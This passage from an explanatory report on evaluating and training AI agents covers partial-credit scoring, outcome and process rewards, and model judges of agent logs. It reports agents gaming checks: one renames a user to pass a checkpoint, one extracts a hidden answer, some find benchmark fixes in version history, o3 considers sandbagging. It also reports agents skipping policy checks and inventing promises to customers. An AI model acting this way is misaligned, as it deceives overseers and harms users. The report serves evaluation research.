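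The ranking can also depend on the choice of weights. Diao and colleagues combine their results into a 100-point score, 70 points of which come from the ten long tasks. Sol gets 10.8 and Qwen 10.5. If only the 30 tasks counted, all equally, Qwen would lead by 15.0 to 12.8.

Partial scores also depend on how they are averaged. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests web agents on gathering and organising information, and divides each task into checkpoints that contain smaller evaluation steps. It reports three partial scores, on the grounds that success rate alone is too coarse. If a task has two checkpoints, and an agent gets the only step of the first right and one of the four steps of the second, it scores 40% when all steps count equally and 62.5% when both checkpoints do.

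| Rule | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Share of checkpoints with every step correct | 0.50 |
| Share of steps correct in each checkpoint, averaged over checkpoints | 0.63 |
| Share of all steps correct | 0.40 |

Easy subgoals can dominate a progress score. AgentBoard includes WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. The progress rate there averages scores for three pages: the search results, the product page and the order confirmation. The results page gets the score of the best product on it, whether or not the agent notices that product, so a sensible search earns a lot of credit. Lemur-70b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b (71.8% against 65.5%) but bought the right product less than half as often (11.6% against 25.9%).

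An agent may also pass a checkpoint in a way that defeats the checkpoint's purpose. In one TheAgentCompany task, the agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user to match. The agent could then pass a checkpoint that only required a message to someone with that name. The risk grows if developers use progress as a reward in training.

Partial credit makes scoring more dependent on experts, because it takes more expert work than a single check on the result. TheAgentCompany took 20 people about 3,000 hours in total, or roughly 17 hours per task, although that includes setting up each task as well as writing its checkpoints. Someone who hadn't written the tasks then reviewed the point values. Ma and colleagues expect the work to grow with task complexity, because longer tasks need more subgoals. Partial credit does make the score less coarse, but it covers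 only the progress that the task writers foresaw, so it does little to capture emergent behaviour.

### Why grade the result and not the path

Given these problems, an evaluator could reasonably refuse to score progress at all. The customer in run C is no better off than the customer in run D, however much of the work the agent did. Some half-finished jobs are worse than nothing. For example, a company whose agent stops midway through moving its records may have two incomplete databases. Scoring in proportion to the number of steps completed makes sense only if each step has some value without the rest, and often it doesn't. The large bonus for full completion in TheAgentCompany's formula reflects this.

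Anthropic observes that agents adapt to intermediate results, and that this flexibility makes them useful but also harder to evaluate. A more capable agent is more likely to find a route that the test's writer didn't think of, so grading the path can penalise the agents that have improved. Grading the result avoids this, provided the check accepts every good result. Partial credit also loses much of its statistical advantage once agents pass about half the time.

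This is a good argument for choosing between agents by their results, as long as the results include everything the shop cares about, but it is much weaker when a developer wants to know what to fix. Diao and colleagues divided their five hard long tasks into 20 stages and labelled by hand what happened at each one. Leaving out failures caused by interference between stages, they found that Astra and Sol each succeeded at moving objects 67% of the time. Astra was better at operating mechanisms such as doors and latches, succeeding 94% of the time compared with Sol's 22%. A developer working on Sol would learn far more from these separate rates than from its overall success rate or a single averaged progress score.

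The shop can keep two separate measures. It can compare agents by how many customers get the correct outcome without the agent breaking a rule, and use the individual steps to find where the other runs went wrong. If the shop also requires certain tool calls, as Anthropic's refund check does, it should require only those that every acceptable route needs. That includes issuing the refund but not using the eligibility tool, as run E shows.

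## What happens when success is the only training reward

The shop can keep several measures separate when it evaluates its agent. A developer training an agent has to turn them into a reward, and often that reward is just the pass or fail from a success check. Run B, which issued a refund without checking eligibility, then does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the reward makes the agent more likely to skip the eligibility check again.

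### From a success check to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make actions from well-rewarded attempts more likely and those from poorly rewarded attempts less likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores individual steps. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result.

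Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, barely attempts credit assignment. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task G times, and attempt i earns reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. An attempt with a positive advantage did better than the group's average. Every token the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and a larger advantage gives a stronger push.

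If the four refund runs form one group, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Run | Reward | Advantage | What training does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +1 | Reinforces all six correct steps |
| B | 1 | +1 | Reinforces issuing the refund without the eligibility check |
| C | 0 | −1 | Discourages four correct steps as well as stopping early |
| D | 0 | −1 | Discourages doing nothing |

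Training reinforces B's skipped check as strongly as A's correct conduct, and discourages C's four correct steps as strongly as D's inaction. It even favors skipping the eligibility check over making it. After reading the policy, the agent checked eligibility in runs A and C, whose advantages cancel out, and went straight to the refund only in run B, which has an advantage of +1.

### What more runs correct

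Some of this is bad luck, because the eligibility check didn't cause run C to stop. Accidents like that average out over many runs. Looking up the order gains credit overall, because successful runs almost always include it and some failed runs don't.

The skipped check is harder to correct, because training must include customers for whom the check changes the outcome. Suppose a share e of the training customers are ineligible, and the extra step makes a share f of runs fail, for instance through tool timeouts. If nothing else goes wrong, an agent that checks succeeds with probability 1 − f, and an agent that doesn't check succeeds with probability 1 − e. Checking earns the higher average reward only if e is greater than f. If 1% of customers are ineligible and the eligibility tool fails 2% of the time, the agent would earn more reward by skipping the check.

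Adding ineligible customers to the training tasks would help, but the shop would have to suspect the shortcut first. Other faults, such as telling a traveller the wrong departure time, never affect a reward based on the database, no matter how many runs the developer collects.

### When every run fails

If all the runs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes.) The model learns nothing from the group, even if some runs got much further than others. The same happens when all the runs pass, so a group of runs like A and B doesn't discourage the model from skipping the check. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one success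 and one failure.

On a task that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none 53% of the time. In GRPO, an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group, so developers often sample many attempts per task, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

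Training reinforces a rare success very strongly. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, nearly four times run A's. That helps when the agent has found a good solution to a hard task. But if the attempt passed by extracting the hidden answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of METR's tests, training would reinforce the cheating just as strongly.

### Penalties for tool calls that worked

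Run C's problem gets worse in longer runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites one SWE-bench set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a failed run, whole-run credit gives a wrong tool call on turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions that follow it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out that unnecessary tool calls on easy questions also earn positive credit whenever the run succeeds.

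*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how rewarding only success can damage an agent. The researchers used a multi-turn version of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with tools. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a baseline without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to execute.

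The researchers attribute the decline to penalizing every tool call in a failed run, including calls that worked. In their version of GRPO, the total credit for tool calls within a group is negative exactly when failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, as they did during the decline. The training also gave longer runs more weight, which was enough to turn the total credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. The model often tried again after a failed call, which made failed runs longer, and the retries were penalized too. Training therefore discouraged recovery from errors, although recovery was associated with success in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* data.

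The remedy uses only outcome rewards. It raises the advantages of tool-call tokens just enough that their average isn't negative, compares success with and without tools on the same problem, and trains again on calls from earlier successful runs. Compared with the multi-turn GRPO baseline, average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 4.6 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 3 billion. The smaller model's success rate on WebShop, the simulated online shop, rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Both models are very small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

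### Process rewards in mathematics

The alternative is to give feedback on the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to compare the two approaches thoroughly, using school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the correct final answer, then repeated the procedure. In the process-based version, they trained it to imitate worked solutions written by people.

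They also trained reward models, which score solutions. An outcome reward model predicts at each step whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model judges whether the steps so far are correct and learns this from people who mark the first major mistake in a solution.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
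| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome training nearly matched process training on final answers and needed far less labelling (one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds), but the two methods differed in the reasoning they produced. The last column corresponds to the corrupt share of passes in customer service. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer. The ratings were noisy. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. The 11.4% figure would range from 4.8% to 18.0%.

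Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's verdicts agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers. Run B, by contrast, skipped a check and still produced the right refund.

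*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process feedback on harder, competition-style problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers used the labels to train GPT-4 as a process reward model. It scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices were correct. On recent school and competition exams, it chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

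The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large process reward model labelled these solutions in place of humans, and process feedback again gave better results. But these experiments only tested how well a reward model picks the best of several finished solutions. They didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model had no chance to learn the reward model's weaknesses.

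### Step scores for the refund runs

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards. It normalises the scores of all steps in the group, then gives each step the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end of the run. Suppose a process reward model gives 0 to run B's refund, because no eligibility check came before it, and 1 to each of the other 14 steps in the four runs. After normalisation, each correct step scores +0.27 and the premature refund scores −3.74.

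| Step | Advantage in run A | Run B | Run C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verify the customer | +1.6 | −2.7 | +1.1 |
| Look up the order | +1.3 | −2.9 | +0.8 |
| Read the policy | +1.1 | −3.2 | +0.5 |
| Check eligibility | +0.8 | not taken | +0.3 |
| Issue the refund | +0.5 | −3.5 | not taken |
| Reply | +0.3 | +0.3 | not taken |

Training now discourages the shortcut and reinforces C's correct steps. But B's first three steps, which match A's, get large penalties for a mistake that came later. Training doesn't discourage C from stopping or D from doing nothing, so the shop would have to add a reward for finishing. It would also have to prevent unnecessary steps, because looking up the order a second time could earn another positive score.

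Evidence suggests that step rewards help agents that use tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes ToolRL, a study of reward designs which found that rewarding only the final outcome gave agents too little signal to improve their choice of tools. It also describes EVO-RAG, which scores each search for relevance, redundancy and efficiency. EVO-RAG improved answers to multi-step questions and reduced search depth.

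Scoring the steps can take many extra runs. One approach, which Zhang describes for text reasoning, restarts the model partway through an attempt, lets it continue several times and counts the successes. With ten continuations from each of five points, the shop would need 50 extra runs for every run it scored. It would also have to restore its database before each continuation because, as Zhang warns, giving the model the same text does not recreate the state of its environment.

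A model judge is cheaper. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested several such judges on a simulated support desk by inserting faults into correct runs, including refunds without an eligibility check. A model with 14 billion parameters, instructed to check each step, caught all of those refunds and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But it caught only 18% of the runs where the agent's reply included an invented promise. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. If the shop used the larger judge as its reward, training would discourage skipped checks but leave most invented promises unpunished.

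### Progress that never reaches the goal

An agent that earns rewards for progress may learn to collect them without finishing. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Language models can exploit step rewards in a similar way. According to Zhang, the researchers who developed a method called PURE argue that summing step rewards encourages models to produce "safe" steps that add to the total without helping to solve the problem. PURE instead values a position by the lowest reward among its future steps. That would stop good steps from making up for run B's refund, but it wouldn't penalise run C for stopping.

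Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of progress reward that removes the incentive to go in circles. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that measures how close state s is to the goal. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count. If γ is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. The bicycle would then lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it, so riding in a full circle would earn no extra reward.

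Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the run started. Every way of behaving gains or loses the same amount, so whichever was best without the extra reward is still best with it.

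In the refund task, the potential could be the share of the six steps completed. With γ at 1, run C earns 4/6 along the way and loses it when it stops, so its total is zero, like run D's. If the developer forgot to set the final potential to zero, run C would keep the 4/6.

The guarantee also preserves the faults of the original reward. If skipping the eligibility check was the best policy under the success reward, it remains the best policy unless the shop changes the reward for success itself. Standard GRPO wouldn't benefit from the early signal either. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so their extra rewards add up to the same total, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean.

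The developer therefore needs a method that credits steps separately. *Knowing When to Ask* credits each segment of a run with V(s′) − V(s), where V is the expected reward, or the chance of success if the reward is 0 or 1. This has the same form as the potential-based reward with γ at 1. Suppose run C had a 50% chance of success at the start and an 80% chance after the eligibility check. The four correct steps would share a credit of +0.3, and stopping would get −0.8. The method would correctly penalize stopping rather than the steps before it, but run B's shortcut would still earn credit whenever it led to a pass.

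### DeepSeek's case for outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that outcome rewards can be enough. DeepSeek trained one of the paper's models, R1-Zero, from a base model using GRPO and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded it for either.

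This result counts against a broad reading of the complaint in AutoLibra. Rewarding success can reinforce behaviour that emerges within a run and makes success more likely, such as checking a calculation, but it doesn't encourage good behaviour that leaves the result unchanged.

DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave three reasons for not using them:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
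- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels produced by models may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A model trained against a learned scorer will find ways to exploit it. Retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the training.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. But it found that their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation. DeepSeek adds that its failed attempts don't show that the approach can't work.

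Later research on agents has weakened the objection about defining steps, since each tool call marks a natural boundary. *Knowing When to Ask* works with fewer than ten boundaries per run. Judging the steps is still difficult because, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action is correct, and researchers have to estimate this from the outcome. Of the 42 papers that Zhang analysed in full, 32 proposed methods that respond to the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps.

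*VeriGate* (2026) cites work showing that models trained directly on process scores can still exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned scorer with programs that check whether each step's inputs and outputs match their declared types. Such a check could confirm that a refund request contains a valid order number, but not that the customer is eligible for a refund.

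DeepSeek's success also depended on reliable answers to check against. R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek did little large-scale training on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Checking the single numerical answer to a competition problem comes close to such a measure, but the shop's database comparison doesn't.

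## Reading whole runs, by people and by language models

Anyone who spends a few minutes reading run B can see that the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility, so finding this doesn't require a new success check. But a benchmark produces thousands of runs, some of them longer than a novel, so evaluators now use language models for much of the reading.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of an agent is credible without this reading, which they call log analysis. Besides the run itself, their log includes the instructions, tool descriptions and everything else the agent received before it started, as well as how the grader reached its verdict.

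### Three ways a score can mislead

People use benchmark scores to decide whether an agent is ready for real work. Kirgis and colleagues describe three assumptions behind that decision, any of which can fail without changing the score:

- Internal validity: the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Some agents on SWE-bench found the fix in the code's version history, which made their scores too high. In the other direction, the research lab Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.
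- External validity: the ability carries over to real use. On one set of cybersecurity tests, performance kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million. A test with a small token budget therefore understates what a well-funded user could get from the same agent.
- Safety: the agent did nothing unacceptable along the way. One study of web agents found policy violations in nearly 40% of successful tasks.

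Better success checks could fix some of these problems, but not all. In one test, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. Its answer was the same as one from a model that never considered underperforming, so only the reasoning in the log shows the difference.

### A procedure for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles, which work as a procedure:

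1. Choose what to validate. This determines how accurate the labels must be. If the shop wants to know whether its agent ever deletes customer records, a few confirmed cases are enough, and staff can discard false alarms by hand. The search should therefore miss as little as possible. If the shop wants to know how strongly a habit is linked to success, misses and false alarms both distort the answer.
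2. Confirm that the log is complete. A reader can't tell whether a refund broke the policy if the log leaves out the policy.
3. Build a rubric and check it against human labels. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads some runs, and narrows the question to conditions that a reader can apply consistently. People then label runs that played no part in writing the rubric, and the evaluator compares their labels with the model's.
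4. Relate the labels to outcomes. The evaluator counts how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures. Cheating that occurs almost only in failed runs does little to inflate a success rate. The next step is a risk ratio: if runs with an eligibility check succeed 60% of the time and runs without one 40%, the ratio is 1.5. The evaluator should control for differences between tasks and models, and still shouldn't claim that the check causes success without an experiment.

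### Faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks to find out how often flaws in the benchmark caused failures. They used runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first wrote a rubric based on tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read failed runs alongside the policy and the stored answer. The two models flagged a task if the agent had followed the policy and the customer's instructions but failed because of a flaw in the task. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

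They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking without a valid reason. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth in the stored answer that didn't match the one in the database. Removing these tasks raised the models' average pass^5 (the chance of passing a task in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

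The models would have removed more tasks than the researchers did. In the table, precision is the share of flagged tasks that the researchers also judged faulty, and recall is the share of the 25 faulty tasks that each reviewer flagged. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks independently.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
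| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |

If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 tasks they considered sound. The models' recall may also be overstated, because the researchers checked the tasks after the models had flagged them.

The rise from 20.8% to 40.0% may overstate how much the faults lowered the agents' scores, because removing a faulty task also removes everything else that made it hard. The researchers removed exactly half the tasks, so the agents' average pass^5 on that half must have been about 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Faults explain at least part of this low score, since an agent that follows the policy will fail a task whose stored answer breaks it. If someone repaired the 25 tasks and the agents' average pass^5 on them was then 20%, the average for the whole benchmark would be 30%. It would reach 40% only if the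 repaired tasks were no harder than the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues' rubric also skipped runs that had passed, so it couldn't flag tasks that were too easy. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues had found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues' study is good evidence that faulty tasks lowered the scores, but measuring by how much would require new runs on repaired tasks.

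### Two agents with the same score and different weaknesses

Real customers will try to talk an agent into breaking the rules, and in 13 of the 25 remaining tasks the simulated customer was instructed to do the same. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to find the runs in which the customer got a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant a forbidden request.

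An agent that wrongly gives a refund and an agent that never finishes the conversation both fail the task. The shop would much prefer the second failure, but a success rate can't show how many of each there are. This comparison covers only 13 tasks and two older models. The published check compared the judge with human labels only on the rubric for faulty tasks, so it doesn't show how accurately the judge assessed persuasion.

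### Testing a judge on pairs of runs

In the tests on a simulated support desk, a program changed one step of a scripted agent's correct run and replayed it, which produced 300 faulty runs of six types. Each faulty run differed from its original only in the fault and its consequences. Mohammadi compared each judge's verdicts on the faulty runs with its verdicts on the originals.

The originals matter because a judge that flags half of all faulty runs has detected nothing if it also flags half of the clean ones. Mohammadi therefore measures paired discrimination:

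Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A perfect judge has a Δ of 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart has a Δ of 0.

Mohammadi used a model with 14 billion parameters as a judge and gave it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six faults, including a refund without an eligibility check and a refund of the wrong amount, leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input for the faulty run as for its original. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. The judge flagged certain replies whether or not anything was wrong, including those in 13 of 17 clean runs in which the agent correctly gave a full refund. An evaluator who looked only at recall would therefore have wrongly concluded that the judge caught many of these faults.

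The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Runs | Flagged from request and reply | Δ | Flagged when checking each step | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four faults that leave the reply unchanged | 34% to 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| The agent stops early | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| The reply includes an invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
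| Clean runs | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The step-checking judge rarely compared the reply with what the agent had done. Of Mohammadi's four invented sentences, the judge caught one, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, and the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The judge marked all six steps correct and rated the run clean with 92% confidence. Taking the majority of three readings didn't help, because most of the missed promises were missed in all three readings.

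A model that sees every step can still miss faults if it is told to judge only the reply. When Mohammadi tested the model this way, Δ on the four faults that left the reply unchanged was +0.69 instead of +1.00. The model caught every unauthorised refund but missed most cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

These results come from a synthetic help desk and two small models run on a local computer, and the planted faults were tidier than real ones. When the 14-billion-parameter model acted as the support agent in 60 conversations, a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The Δ of 0 on faults that leave the reply unchanged does generalise to any judge that sees only the request and the reply, because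 it receives the same text for both runs.

### How well judges agree with people on real runs

Judgements of real runs are usually compared with human opinion. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs for success, side effects such as buying something the user hadn't asked for, and pointless repetition.

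None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision on success, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge called successful were failures according to the experts. The benchmarks' own success checks had higher precision, at 83.8%, but counted only 55.9% of the successful runs as successful. One check rejected the sentence "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because the stored answer was just the park's name.

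The table shows what this did to success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's own checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent, and the checks underrated them all. Both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher. The judge overrated Qwen by 19 points, more than twice as much as any other agent. One possible reason is that judges tend to accept what an agent writes about its own work. In one run, Qwen opened the wrong product page and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this.

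Side effects are closer to the AutoLibra complaint, and the judges were much worse at finding them. Lù and colleagues tried four versions of a judge built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. With the best version, only 7.2% of the runs flagged for side effects had any. The judge was much better at recognising repetition, where at least 78% of the runs it flagged were correctly identified.

A developer needs to know where a run went wrong as well as whether it did. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with software experience mark the errors in 148 runs on GAIA and SWE-bench tasks. The annotators found 841 errors, nearly six per run, and recorded the place and type of each. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which reuses these runs, defines joint accuracy as the share of a judge's reported errors that match a human annotation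 in both place and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest joint accuracy, at 18.3% on the GAIA runs and 5.0% on the SWE-bench runs. Its accuracy on place alone was higher, at 54.6% and 23.8%.

Length was part of the problem, as accuracy fell on longer runs. The SWE-bench runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process the longest ones. Finding the exact step is hard enough that a judge can do worse than a simple guess. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o was given only each step's name, status and attributes, and it never picked the exact step the annotators marked. Always guessing the middle of the run would have been right 10% of the time on GAIA and 3% on SWE-bench.

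Newer models and better tools have improved on this, though the tests use different runs and can't be compared directly:

- *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a system for diagnosing failed coding runs. It found the exact faulty step in 40% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in 62% to 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the step, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more often right about what had gone wrong (52.9% against 45.9%).
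- *CodeTracer* (2026) also organises coding runs before a model reads them. With Claude Sonnet 4, it found 55% of the steps that contributed to a failure, and 41% of the steps it flagged were correct.
- *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tests judges on agents that search for and combine information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the first error only 11% of the time, or 15% when it worked through the coding tool Claude Code.

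None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. On this evidence, a judge can often point a developer to the right part of a coding run, but someone should look at the run before acting on the judge's diagnosis.

### Rules for the record, or one cheap reading

Having people read runs is expensive. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per run and earned $12.66 for each. Two systems from 2026 aim to make the routine part of this work much cheaper. One uses no judge, and the other calls a judge only once.

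Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, checks which documents an agent searched for, opened and cited. A program compares this record with a contract, which lists the places the agent must look and the information that is off limits because of its date or the user's role. The software drafts the contract by watching the agent work, and a person corrects it. The score is

S = (w_a × S_answer + w_t × S_path) × (1 − v)²

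S_answer measures whether the answer was right, S_path measures whether the agent gathered the right evidence, and w_a and w_t are their weights. The violation rate v acts as a softer version of Cao and colleagues' gate. If v is 50%, the agent keeps a quarter of its score.

In Flynt's main example, an agent said that a page had not been created on a particular day. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. GroundEval scored the response 0, while two language models scored it 0.90 and 0.85. This is weak evidence about judges that read whole runs, because the two models saw only the question and the response. The response was also wrong, so comparing it with a stored answer would have caught the error too.

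*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which Huawei uses on its own agents. A language model first writes rules for recognising suspicious outputs in a particular kind of work. For each new run, a program applies the rules and shortens the record to 50,000 characters, cutting least from the suspicious steps. A judge model then writes a full report in a single call. Phan and colleagues used 73 failed runs to compare LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which calls the model several times per run. With GPT-5 mini as the judge in both systems, LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total and took about half an hour, while AgentRx cost $2.46 and took more than four hours.

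LiteTrajEval found a problem in 98% of the failed runs in one dataset and 90% in the other. The rules alone found only 57% and 31%, because many failures produce no error message. For example, one customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and keep the rest of the order. The shop's software could cancel only whole orders, so the agent cancelled everything, and no tool call failed.

| | GroundEval | LiteTrajEval |
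| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up | Software to record the agent's tool calls, and a contract that a person reviews | A few model calls for each kind of work |
| Scoring cost | No model calls | About 0.6 cents per run with GPT-5 mini |
| Known gaps | Evidence that reached the agent outside recorded tool calls, and requirements missing from the contract | Some failures on the customer's side, such as wrong information or a missing confirmation |
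| Not measured | Agreement with human readers | False alarms |

The lack of a false-alarm rate is a serious problem because all 73 runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%. Mohammadi's smaller judge nearly did that, flagging 397 of 400 runs. LiteTrajEval also named the right part of the run more often than AgentRx, but wrong guesses didn't lower its score. In the garden hose example, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx named one.

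The two approaches catch different problems. A contract for the refund task could require the agent to open the order and the policy before it pays. That rule would catch an agent that opened neither, using almost no computation and giving the same result every time. But it would pass both run B and run E, in which the agent worked out eligibility for itself. Telling those runs apart requires reading the agent's reasoning, which a judge can do if the shortened record still contains it.

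### Who checks the judge

A judge can be wrong, so someone has to evaluate it. If another model does that, someone has to evaluate the second model, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues consider this objection and a practical one, that the money might be better spent on more runs. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished run is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps, so a poor agent can still be a good judge. They also think that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. The results on TRAIL only partly fit the first point. Even strong models did badly as judges there, where they had to find errors of any type rather than one specified behaviour.

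Human labels end the regress. Suppose a judge flags a share q of the shop's runs for skipping the eligibility check. People label a sample of runs, which shows that the judge catches a share r of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the clean runs. If the true share of runs with a skipped check is p, the formula for a success check's errors applies here too: q = rp + f(1 − p). Solving it for p gives

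p = (q − f) / (r − f)

If q is 20%, r is 90% and f is 10%, then p is 12.5%. The shop gets a better estimate than the judge's own count without labelling every run. The denominator, r − f, measures the same thing as Mohammadi's Δ. When it is zero, the judge's verdicts are useless, however many runs the shop labels.

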